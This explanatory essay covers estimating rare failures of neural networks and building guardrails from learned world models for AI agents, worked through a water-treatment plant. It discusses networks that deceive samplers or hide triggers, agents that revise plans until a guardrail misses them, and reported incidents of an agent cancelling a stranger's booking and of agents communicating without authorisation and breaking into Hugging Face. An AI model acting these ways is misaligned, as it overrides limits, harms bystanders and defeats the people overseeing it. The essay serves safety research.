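Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes roughly this much time and gives roughly this error, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The advice can't be much longer than the list of weights. The error is averaged over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, because the advice for a single question could contain the answer.

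The argument for the principle is that a surprising result must have a cause. Suppose a circuit turns 100 input bits into a 0 or a 1. A simple calculation puts the share of 1s at half, but the true share is 49 percent. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator could find it too if, for example, only the first 10 bits affected the output and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations gave a 1. The estimator would use the advice to ignore the other 90 bits and then check all 1,024 combinations.

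Nobody has proved that such a cause always exists. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call a broader version of the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The broader version would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's overview gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as its output. For example, seeing that two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs does not justify assuming that they are correlated on others. The rule is meant to stop the estimate from depending on good behaviour in the samples, because a deceptive network could behave well on every sampled input.

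The overview illustrates the rule with a problem from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over the numbers up to 2^30, which is about a billion:

S = (1/2^30) × Σ λ(i)

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers chosen at random and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. Their λ values add up to 40. The sampling estimate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04, based on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate is 40 ÷ 2^30, or about 0.00000004, based on the assumption that the unchecked values cancel out.

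If λ behaves like a series of independent coin tosses, S will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero. The sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is about 1,000 times more accurate. This accuracy comes almost entirely from two presumptions, not from the 1,000 checked numbers. The first, which mathematicians have proved, is that even and odd are about equally common. The second, still unproved, is that one value of λ gives no information about the others.

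A false presumption can ruin the estimate. Suppose the advice suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. If there are 2^n possible inputs, the estimate must be 100 ÷ 2^n, which is almost zero for large n. If the network in fact always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this would exist. Without that explanation in the advice, the estimator would report almost no risk for a network that had failed on every input checked.

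### Cumulant propagation, step by step

ARC's best-developed estimator uses cumulants, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulant is the mean. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much each quantity varies and how much quantities vary together. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution differs from a Gaussian.

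Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn. In an invented example, a network has two independent Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The first layer computes z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and z₂ = 4x₁ − 3x₂. Each has mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25. Their covariance is 12 − 12 = 0.
2. The network replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 25, this gives a mean of 5 ÷ √(2π), or 1.99, and a variance of 8.52.
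3. The second layer subtracts one result from the other. The difference, u, has mean 0 and variance 2 × 8.52 = 17.04.
4. The network applies ReLU again to produce its output. If u were Gaussian, the average output would be √17.04 ÷ √(2π), or 1.65.

The true average is 1.41. The estimate is too high because u isn't Gaussian. For example, u is exactly zero a quarter of the time, whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative. Including the fourth-order cumulant of u lowers the estimate to 1.56.

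This network is far too narrow for the method to work well. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, and such sums are usually close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues found that if they tracked cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/n^K. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider, so they had to treat those separately. Without that correction, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

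### Where the method beats sampling

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, their best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was around 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

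They also proved that for any fixed depth, the method's advantage is proportional to the network's width if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial operations between layers, so it doesn't strictly apply to ReLU. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations instead of seconds, and their current code spends most of its time on steps that add little to the count.

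The results for rare events are more relevant to predicting harm. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They gave the new method about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. Sampling did worse than always estimating zero when the true probability was below one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30 percent at probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it still beat every alternative they tried down to nearly one in 57 million.

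Developers could also train a network to reduce the estimated probability of a failure that never appears in its training data. In a small initial test that did not involve rare events, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights, and training changes them.

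*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC has offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, entrants may use sampling, so the contest will also test ARC's expectation that the best algorithm avoids it.

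### Earlier tests on language models

ARC tried to estimate rare outputs of trained networks before it turned to random networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton fed each model random sequences of a particular kind, such as English words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often a given token would be its top choice. The tokens they chose had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of sequence, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

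Two of their four methods used importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other also allowed for interactions between tokens. A third method fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The fourth, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), collected n sets of activations from the end of the model and split each into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then treated the parts as independent and recombined them:

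estimate = share of the n² combinations aᵢ + bⱼ that produce the token

65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, but both importance sampling methods still did better than QLD. The Gaussian method was barely better than always guessing the same number.

Wu and Hilton still wanted methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can still estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. A network with a well-hidden trigger might pose a similar problem.

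Their ranking depended partly on the scoring rule. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compared the methods on the same models with a scoring rule that doesn't need this adjustment. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens. A new method that applies splitting to the activations was closer on average but more erratic, and QLD still did better when the scoring rule heavily penalised underestimates. Someone who wants to avoid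 missing a harm might therefore prefer QLD, despite its extra false alarms.

### Obstacles to using the method on real models

The most serious obstacle is that training adds structure that random weights lack. Cumulant propagation works in wide random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. *Competing with sampling* explains that this can fail even in a two-layer network if only the second layer has been trained, because the high-order cumulants may then be the largest. ARC had made progress on that case by 2025 but had not solved it. Its contest announcement says that designing good estimators for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models". ARC is betting that it can start with a random network and adapt the estimator after each step of training. According to its overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe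 such structure and use it as advice, and continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

Real inputs also don't follow a simple distribution. ARC would accept samples of the inputs, but not of the model's behaviour, because training might have shaped the model to fool people and nothing has shaped nature that way. Researchers could use the samples to fit a mathematical description of the inputs, then calculate the model's average behaviour over that description. This seems reasonable for the river at the water plant, but less so for the doses if software searches for ones that the network will approve.

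Another obstacle comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that someone could rewrite any program, including a neural network, so that no efficient inspection of the result would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. ARC therefore wants to record each new structure as it forms during training, before anything can hide it. If this took as much computation as the training itself, it would double the total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But an operator who buys a finished network would benefit only if the seller had kept such a record.

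ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason. The plant's network might usually forecast "safe" because the contaminant will stay low, but one day forecast "safe" because the dose will coat the sensor. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag that forecast even though the output looks the same. According to the overview, nobody has stated this goal as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Johnston and colleagues got mixed results from detectors that go by this name, but such experiments don't supply the missing definition.

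### What it would take to certify the plant's network

Engineers would first have to show that the estimator works on trained networks like the plant's. They could compare its estimates with sampling results for failures common enough to sample, then test it on networks with planted rare failures. They would also need to know how often it gives a dangerously low estimate for a single network, since the matching sampling principle is only about average accuracy.

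They would also need a description of the inputs that includes floods, sensor faults and unusual doses, each about as often as it occurs in use. To catch a model that behaves well only in tests, Wu and Hilton suggest a very broad distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive in use.

Even a perfect estimate from the weights would describe only the network's outputs, not whether its forecasts are true. Whether a change causes a breach depends on the river and the chemistry. For example, an estimator could correctly calculate that the network will approve 98 percent of proposals, even if one in 50 of the approved proposals causes a breach because the network ignores organic matter.

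ARC hopes the advice would include every fact the model learns in training. The estimator might then expose a network that had learned about a danger but didn't report it. If the plant's network had never learned about organic matter, the advice wouldn't cover organic matter either, so the estimator couldn't expose the network this way.

The estimator could check forecasts in cases where people already know the correct answer. For example, it could estimate how often the network would approve an overdose that chemists know causes a breach. But the plant's network is small, so the engineers could measure this by running it many times instead. At a thousandth of a second per run, a billion runs would take less than 12 days, and if none failed, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about three in a billion. The estimator would be more useful for rarer failures or for models that take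 much longer to run.

For other doses, the engineers could pair the network with a chemical model and calculate how often the network predicts a safe outcome when the chemical model predicts a breach, but the result would be only as reliable as the chemical model.

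## Using the predictor to approve or block an agent's actions

Once the water plant's engineers have estimated the network's error rates, they can use it as a guardrail and block any change whose forecast is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a breach and F the cost of blocking a harmless change. If the network forecasts a breach with probability p, approving the change costs p × M on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

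p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a breach costs 999 times as much as a needlessly blocked change, the threshold is 0.1 percent.

The plant can also send a proposed change to its chemist for review. Suppose the chemist is always right and a review costs a tenth as much as a needlessly blocked change. The cheapest policy is then to approve changes with a risk below about 0.01 percent, block those with a risk above 90 percent, and send only the rest to the chemist.

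These rules need forecasts that are calibrated near the threshold, which is hard to check when the threshold is low. Among 1,000 changes with a true risk of 0.1 percent, the operators would expect only one breach. They could use a cautious Bayesian bound in place of the forecast, but they would block more harmless changes. The rules also need a finite M. If no saving could make up for a harm, the threshold falls to zero and the guardrail blocks everything, so people have to choose the largest risk they would accept.

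### One harmful proposal in 10,000

Suppose an AI agent makes 1 million proposals, of which 100 are harmful. The guardrail has a miss rate of 1 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, so on average it gives these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 19,998 |
| Approved | 1 | 979,902 |

The guardrail has cut the share of harmful proposals from one in 10,000 overall to about one in 980,000 among those it approves. But only one in 203 blocked proposals is harmful. If a chemist spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them all takes about 3,350 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. After hundreds of false alarms, the chemist may come to expect the next one to be false. If the chemist wrongly releases 10 percent of the harmful proposals, about ten get through, which is ten times as many as the network missed.

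### When training rewards approval

The figures above assume that the agent's proposals are independent of the network's errors. That assumption can fail if the agent may revise blocked plans and try again. Suppose the guardrail returns each blocked plan for revision, and every new version of a harmful plan has an independent 1 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of k versions passes is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10 percent for 10 versions and 63 percent for 100. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent stops revising when a version passes, whether that version is safe or the network wrongly predicts that it is.

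Training can make this worse if developers reward an agent for getting its proposals approved. It then strengthens whatever habits led to approval, including any that produce harmful plans of the kind the network misses. If all the agent's harmful plans end up being of that kind, the network will miss all of them in use, although its miss rate on the old test set would still be 1 percent.

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting inside a learned model, have for years seen agents exploit the model's errors. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned model of a video game. Some early agents found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. In the least random version of the model, the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. An agent trained there survived for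 an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100 in the model, but only 193 in the real game, where an agent acting at random survived for 210. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, its errors became harder for agents to exploit. One agent trained that way survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

A more recent paper, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), proposes a way to repair the model. It illustrates the problem with a maze in which a planned route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. The method shows a judge two imagined routes, asks which is more physically realistic, and retrains the model on the answers. Most of the questions are about places where several copies of the model disagree. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted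 moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the questions started from places chosen evenly. These percentages don't measure how often a planner exploits the model's errors. The retrained model still predicted about one move in 36 wrongly, and a planner that looks for shortcuts will favour errors that let it pass through a wall.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitable error almost always remains. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that does better in reality. If an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or they all tie, either in the model's ranking or in reality. This holds even among policies that are nearly the best possible.

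The same work also limits how serious the misranking can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the agent effectively looks h steps ahead, and the model's probabilities for a single step are never off by more than δ. The model then can't misrank two policies by more than about

δ × h²

With δ = 0.001, this is 0.1 out of a possible 10 for an agent that looks 10 steps ahead, and 10 out of a possible 100 for one that looks 100 steps ahead. The misranking may be much smaller in practice. However, δ is the largest error for any state and action, and the plant's tests estimate only the average error.

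Short forecasts seem to help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards for an agent that swings up a two-part pendulum, over ten episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that the agent had little chance to exploit the model because it looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. This was one simple task, but a dosing agent that plans a few hours ahead and revises its plan after each reading would have some of the same protection.

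### Skalse's chess player

Skalse's chess example combines a learned model with a proof about the agent. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess-playing AI in n moves or fewer. Skalse proposed four steps instead of relying on human opponents to find its weaknesses:

1. Train a network to model the rules of chess.
2. Use held-out tests to bound the share of positions and moves that the network gets wrong.
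3. Verify that, under the learned rules, no sequence of n moves or fewer defeats the player.
4. Compare the learned rules with each real game as it happens. If the network makes a wrong prediction, stop the player or switch it to a safe mode.

This works only if the rules are easier to learn than good play. Skalse expected that they would be, and the Othello network supports his view, since it learned from games of random play to make moves that were almost all legal.

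An error by the network can still make the proof wrong. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 24 million ways to play five moves against a fixed player, containing about 50 million moves in total, counting the player's replies. A network that is wrong about one move in a million would make around 50 errors among them, if errors are as common there as in the tests. Most would not matter, but one could be a missing move that gives checkmate. To expect only one error in 100 such proofs, the developers would need an error rate of one in 5 billion, and by the 3/n rule they would have to test 15 billion moves without finding an error. They could do so for chess, because an ordinary program can supply the right answers, but nobody has such a program for a river. Skalse called chess a toy example because the developers could use the ordinary program instead of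 the network.

Training a player only to win real games does not particularly favour moves that lead to the network's errors. But if the developers keep retraining the player until the proof succeeds, they will accept the first version that shows no defeat under the learned rules. That version may be very hard to beat, or the learned rules may leave out the moves that beat it.

Step 4 catches some of these errors. Suppose the network never learned *en passant*, a rare way of capturing a pawn. The first time an opponent uses it, the developers see that the learned rules are wrong and can stop the player, usually while the game is still undecided. But if that capture is also checkmate, they discover the error only once the game is lost.

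### Whether any algorithm can check an agent

Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that such checks can never be complete. They consider an agent made of a language model and a computer that can run any program, and call it unsafe if it ever runs a program that behaves identically to some known dangerous one. Such an agent could run an ordinary program and, if that program finishes, run the dangerous one. To predict whether this agent is unsafe, a checker must predict whether the ordinary program will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

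The paper concludes that no guardrail can be both sound, meaning that it blocks every dangerous program, and complete, meaning that it blocks nothing else. The proof is correct, but a guardrail can still be sound without being complete. One that blocks everything is sound, and so is one that approves only programs it can show to be harmless. The second kind will block some harmless programs, but people may well accept that.

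*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, proposes a "gatekeeper" that uses this approach. Under the guaranteed safe AI scheme it follows, an AI runs only with a checked proof that its probability of causing serious harm is below a set limit. A black-box network could help to search for the proof, because checking a finished proof is easy even when finding one is hard. But it couldn't serve as the world model, because Dalrymple requires one that people have audited.

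Franco and Gershenson's other results are more relevant to the plant. If an agent has limited memory and time, and an algorithm can check whether a program is on the list of dangerous ones, then an algorithm can also decide whether the agent is safe, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. In the worst case, a checker that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible state of the agent's memory. A memory of just 50 bits has more than 10^15 states, which would take about 36 years to check at a million a second. An agent that can only choose one of 20 doses is far easier to check. Restricting an agent to approved tools helps less if one of them can run arbitrary code, because the agent can pass a dangerous program to that tool as data.

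Franco and Gershenson also prove that two agents can each be safe alone and dangerous together. At the plant, one agent might raise the dose while another slows the flow, keeping the chemical in the water longer. A guardrail that checks only one of these changes could correctly classify it as harmless. They claim only that complete verification is impossible, not that nobody can build a safe agent.

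### Safeguards while the agent runs

The plant's guardrail will sometimes be wrong, so the operators need other protections, such as refusing any proposal unlike those the network was trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows why. When a robot's world model simulated actions that led into an unfamiliar region, it predicted that the robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe state. A guardrail that relied on this forecast would approve the actions. The paper's method treats a forecast as unsafe when the models in an ensemble disagree too much about it, but this fails if the models share an error.

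The operators can also compare forecasts with outcomes and become more cautious as the errors grow. Suppose the plant has a model that predicts the contaminant level hour by hour, and the operators add a margin to each prediction to get an upper bound. Whenever a reading exceeds the bound, they raise the margin by 0.95 micrograms, and otherwise they lower it by 0.05. Over time, about one reading in 20 exceeds the bound, even if conditions slowly change. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies a related method to robots. The method uses recent forecast errors to calculate a range of states the robot might be in, then evaluates each action using the least safe state in that range.

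Monitoring helps only with harms that develop slowly. Suppose the contaminant starts at 40 micrograms, the limit is 80, and the operators take two hours to correct a dose. If the level rises by 5 micrograms an hour, it takes eight hours to reach the limit, so hourly readings leave plenty of time to correct the dose. If it reaches 80 in half an hour, the first reading that differs from the forecast already shows a breach. When a harm is irreversible, the monitor may detect the predictor's error only after the harm has happened, so the check has to be right before the agent acts.

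Lu and Bengio's *AI Safety* (2026) gives a minor example. An Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user asked it to undo this at once, but it couldn't restore the booking. In a far more serious incident, staff at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication between agents in May 2026 but didn't recognise what it meant. By the time security monitoring led to a wider investigation on 19 July, the agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

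A second predictor, such as the chemical model suggested earlier, can catch an error before the action. If both predictors have a miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ, the share of harmful proposals that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 1 percent and no correlation, this is 0.01 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.31 percent, about 30 times as high. If the two predictors' false alarms are independent, blocking whatever either one flags also nearly doubles the false alarms, from 19,998 to about 39,600 in the earlier example. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that shared data and shared internal representations can make components fail together. An AI model that both proposes actions and predicts their effects may likewise miss the same danger twice.

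Narrow permissions limit the damage even when every predictor is wrong. The plant could fit a pump that can't change the dose by more than 10 percent a day, whatever the agent requests or the network forecasts. A booking system that let people cancel only their own reservations would have stopped the gym agent without predicting anything.

Finally, the plant needs a safe fallback for when it blocks a change. Stopping the dosing could leave germs in the water, so the fallback might be yesterday's dose. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback can avoid failure from it and reach a condition that it can safely maintain. The guardrail should approve an action only if the next state is recoverable. As long as the fallback works as assumed, refusing an action keeps the system recoverable,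 so the system can become unrecoverable only if the guardrail approves a harmful action. If yesterday's dose becomes dangerous during a flood, the town won't be protected even when the guardrail is right to refuse a change.

### Tests of guardrails built on learned world models

Mootz and colleagues also studied how many safe actions a guardrail must refuse. The guardrail decides from the world model's internal summary of the situation, so it has to treat a safe case and a harmful one alike if their summaries are the same. The researchers group similar situations and actions into cells and measure the "overlap", the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a harmful one. If a guardrail makes one decision per cell and catches every harmful case in the data, its false alarm rate must be at least as high as the overlap.

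Suppose a model of the plant distinguishes only warm days from cold ones. The log contains 400 safe changes and 60 harmful ones on warm days, and 600 safe changes on cold days. To catch every harmful change, the guardrail has to refuse all changes on warm days, which gives a false alarm rate of 40 percent (400 of the 1,000 safe changes). Now suppose the model also records whether the river is muddy, and all 60 harmful changes but only 50 of the safe ones happened on warm, muddy days. The guardrail could then refuse changes only on those days, and the false alarm rate would fall to 5 percent.

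One experiment compared three guardrails for a simulated ball that has to get past an obstacle visible only to a camera. Conformal calibration gave all three the same upper limit on the miss rate, so they differed in how often they raised false alarms. The first guardrail used the world model's own summary, and the second used a world model trained partly on safety labels. The third, which used a separate network trained only on safety labels, had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A world model trained to predict well may therefore discard details that a guardrail needs, and the plant might do better with a separate network for judging harm.

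Results for AI agents that use computers are less consistent. *SafePred* (2026) added a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, and on one set of tasks the agent's compliance with safety policies rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent. A competing guardrail reached 92.9 percent, so this kind of prediction may not have been necessary for much of the gain.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. By default, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their consequences. The table compares agents without forecasts with agents whose actions the guardrail could block and send back for revision.

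| Agent | Safety score, computer tasks | Completion score, computer tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer on the computer tasks, but only one safer on the household tasks. It also used 6.3 times as much text processing on the computer tasks. When the agents could see the forecasts but the guardrail couldn't block anything, two of the four became less safe on the computer tasks. In those tests, agents that asked for a forecast usually changed their action, but the new action was safer at most 20 percent of the time.

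None of these scores is a miss rate. Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately and found that a predictor could be fairly accurate and still miss many risky actions, especially several steps ahead. *StepGuard* (2026), which checks each action without a world model, had 307 false alarms and 268 misses. Many of the false alarms came from overreacting to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context. Detecting the missed cases often required connecting several steps that looked harmless separately.

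Zhao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the forecasts, and some of the safety gains remained. An agent may become safer simply because something interrupts it and makes it choose again. The plant's operators should therefore run the same comparison in a simulator, with the network's real forecasts and with forecasts shuffled at random among the proposals. If the shuffled forecasts prevent as many breaches as the real ones while blocking the same number of changes, the guardrail's record is no evidence that the network can predict harm.
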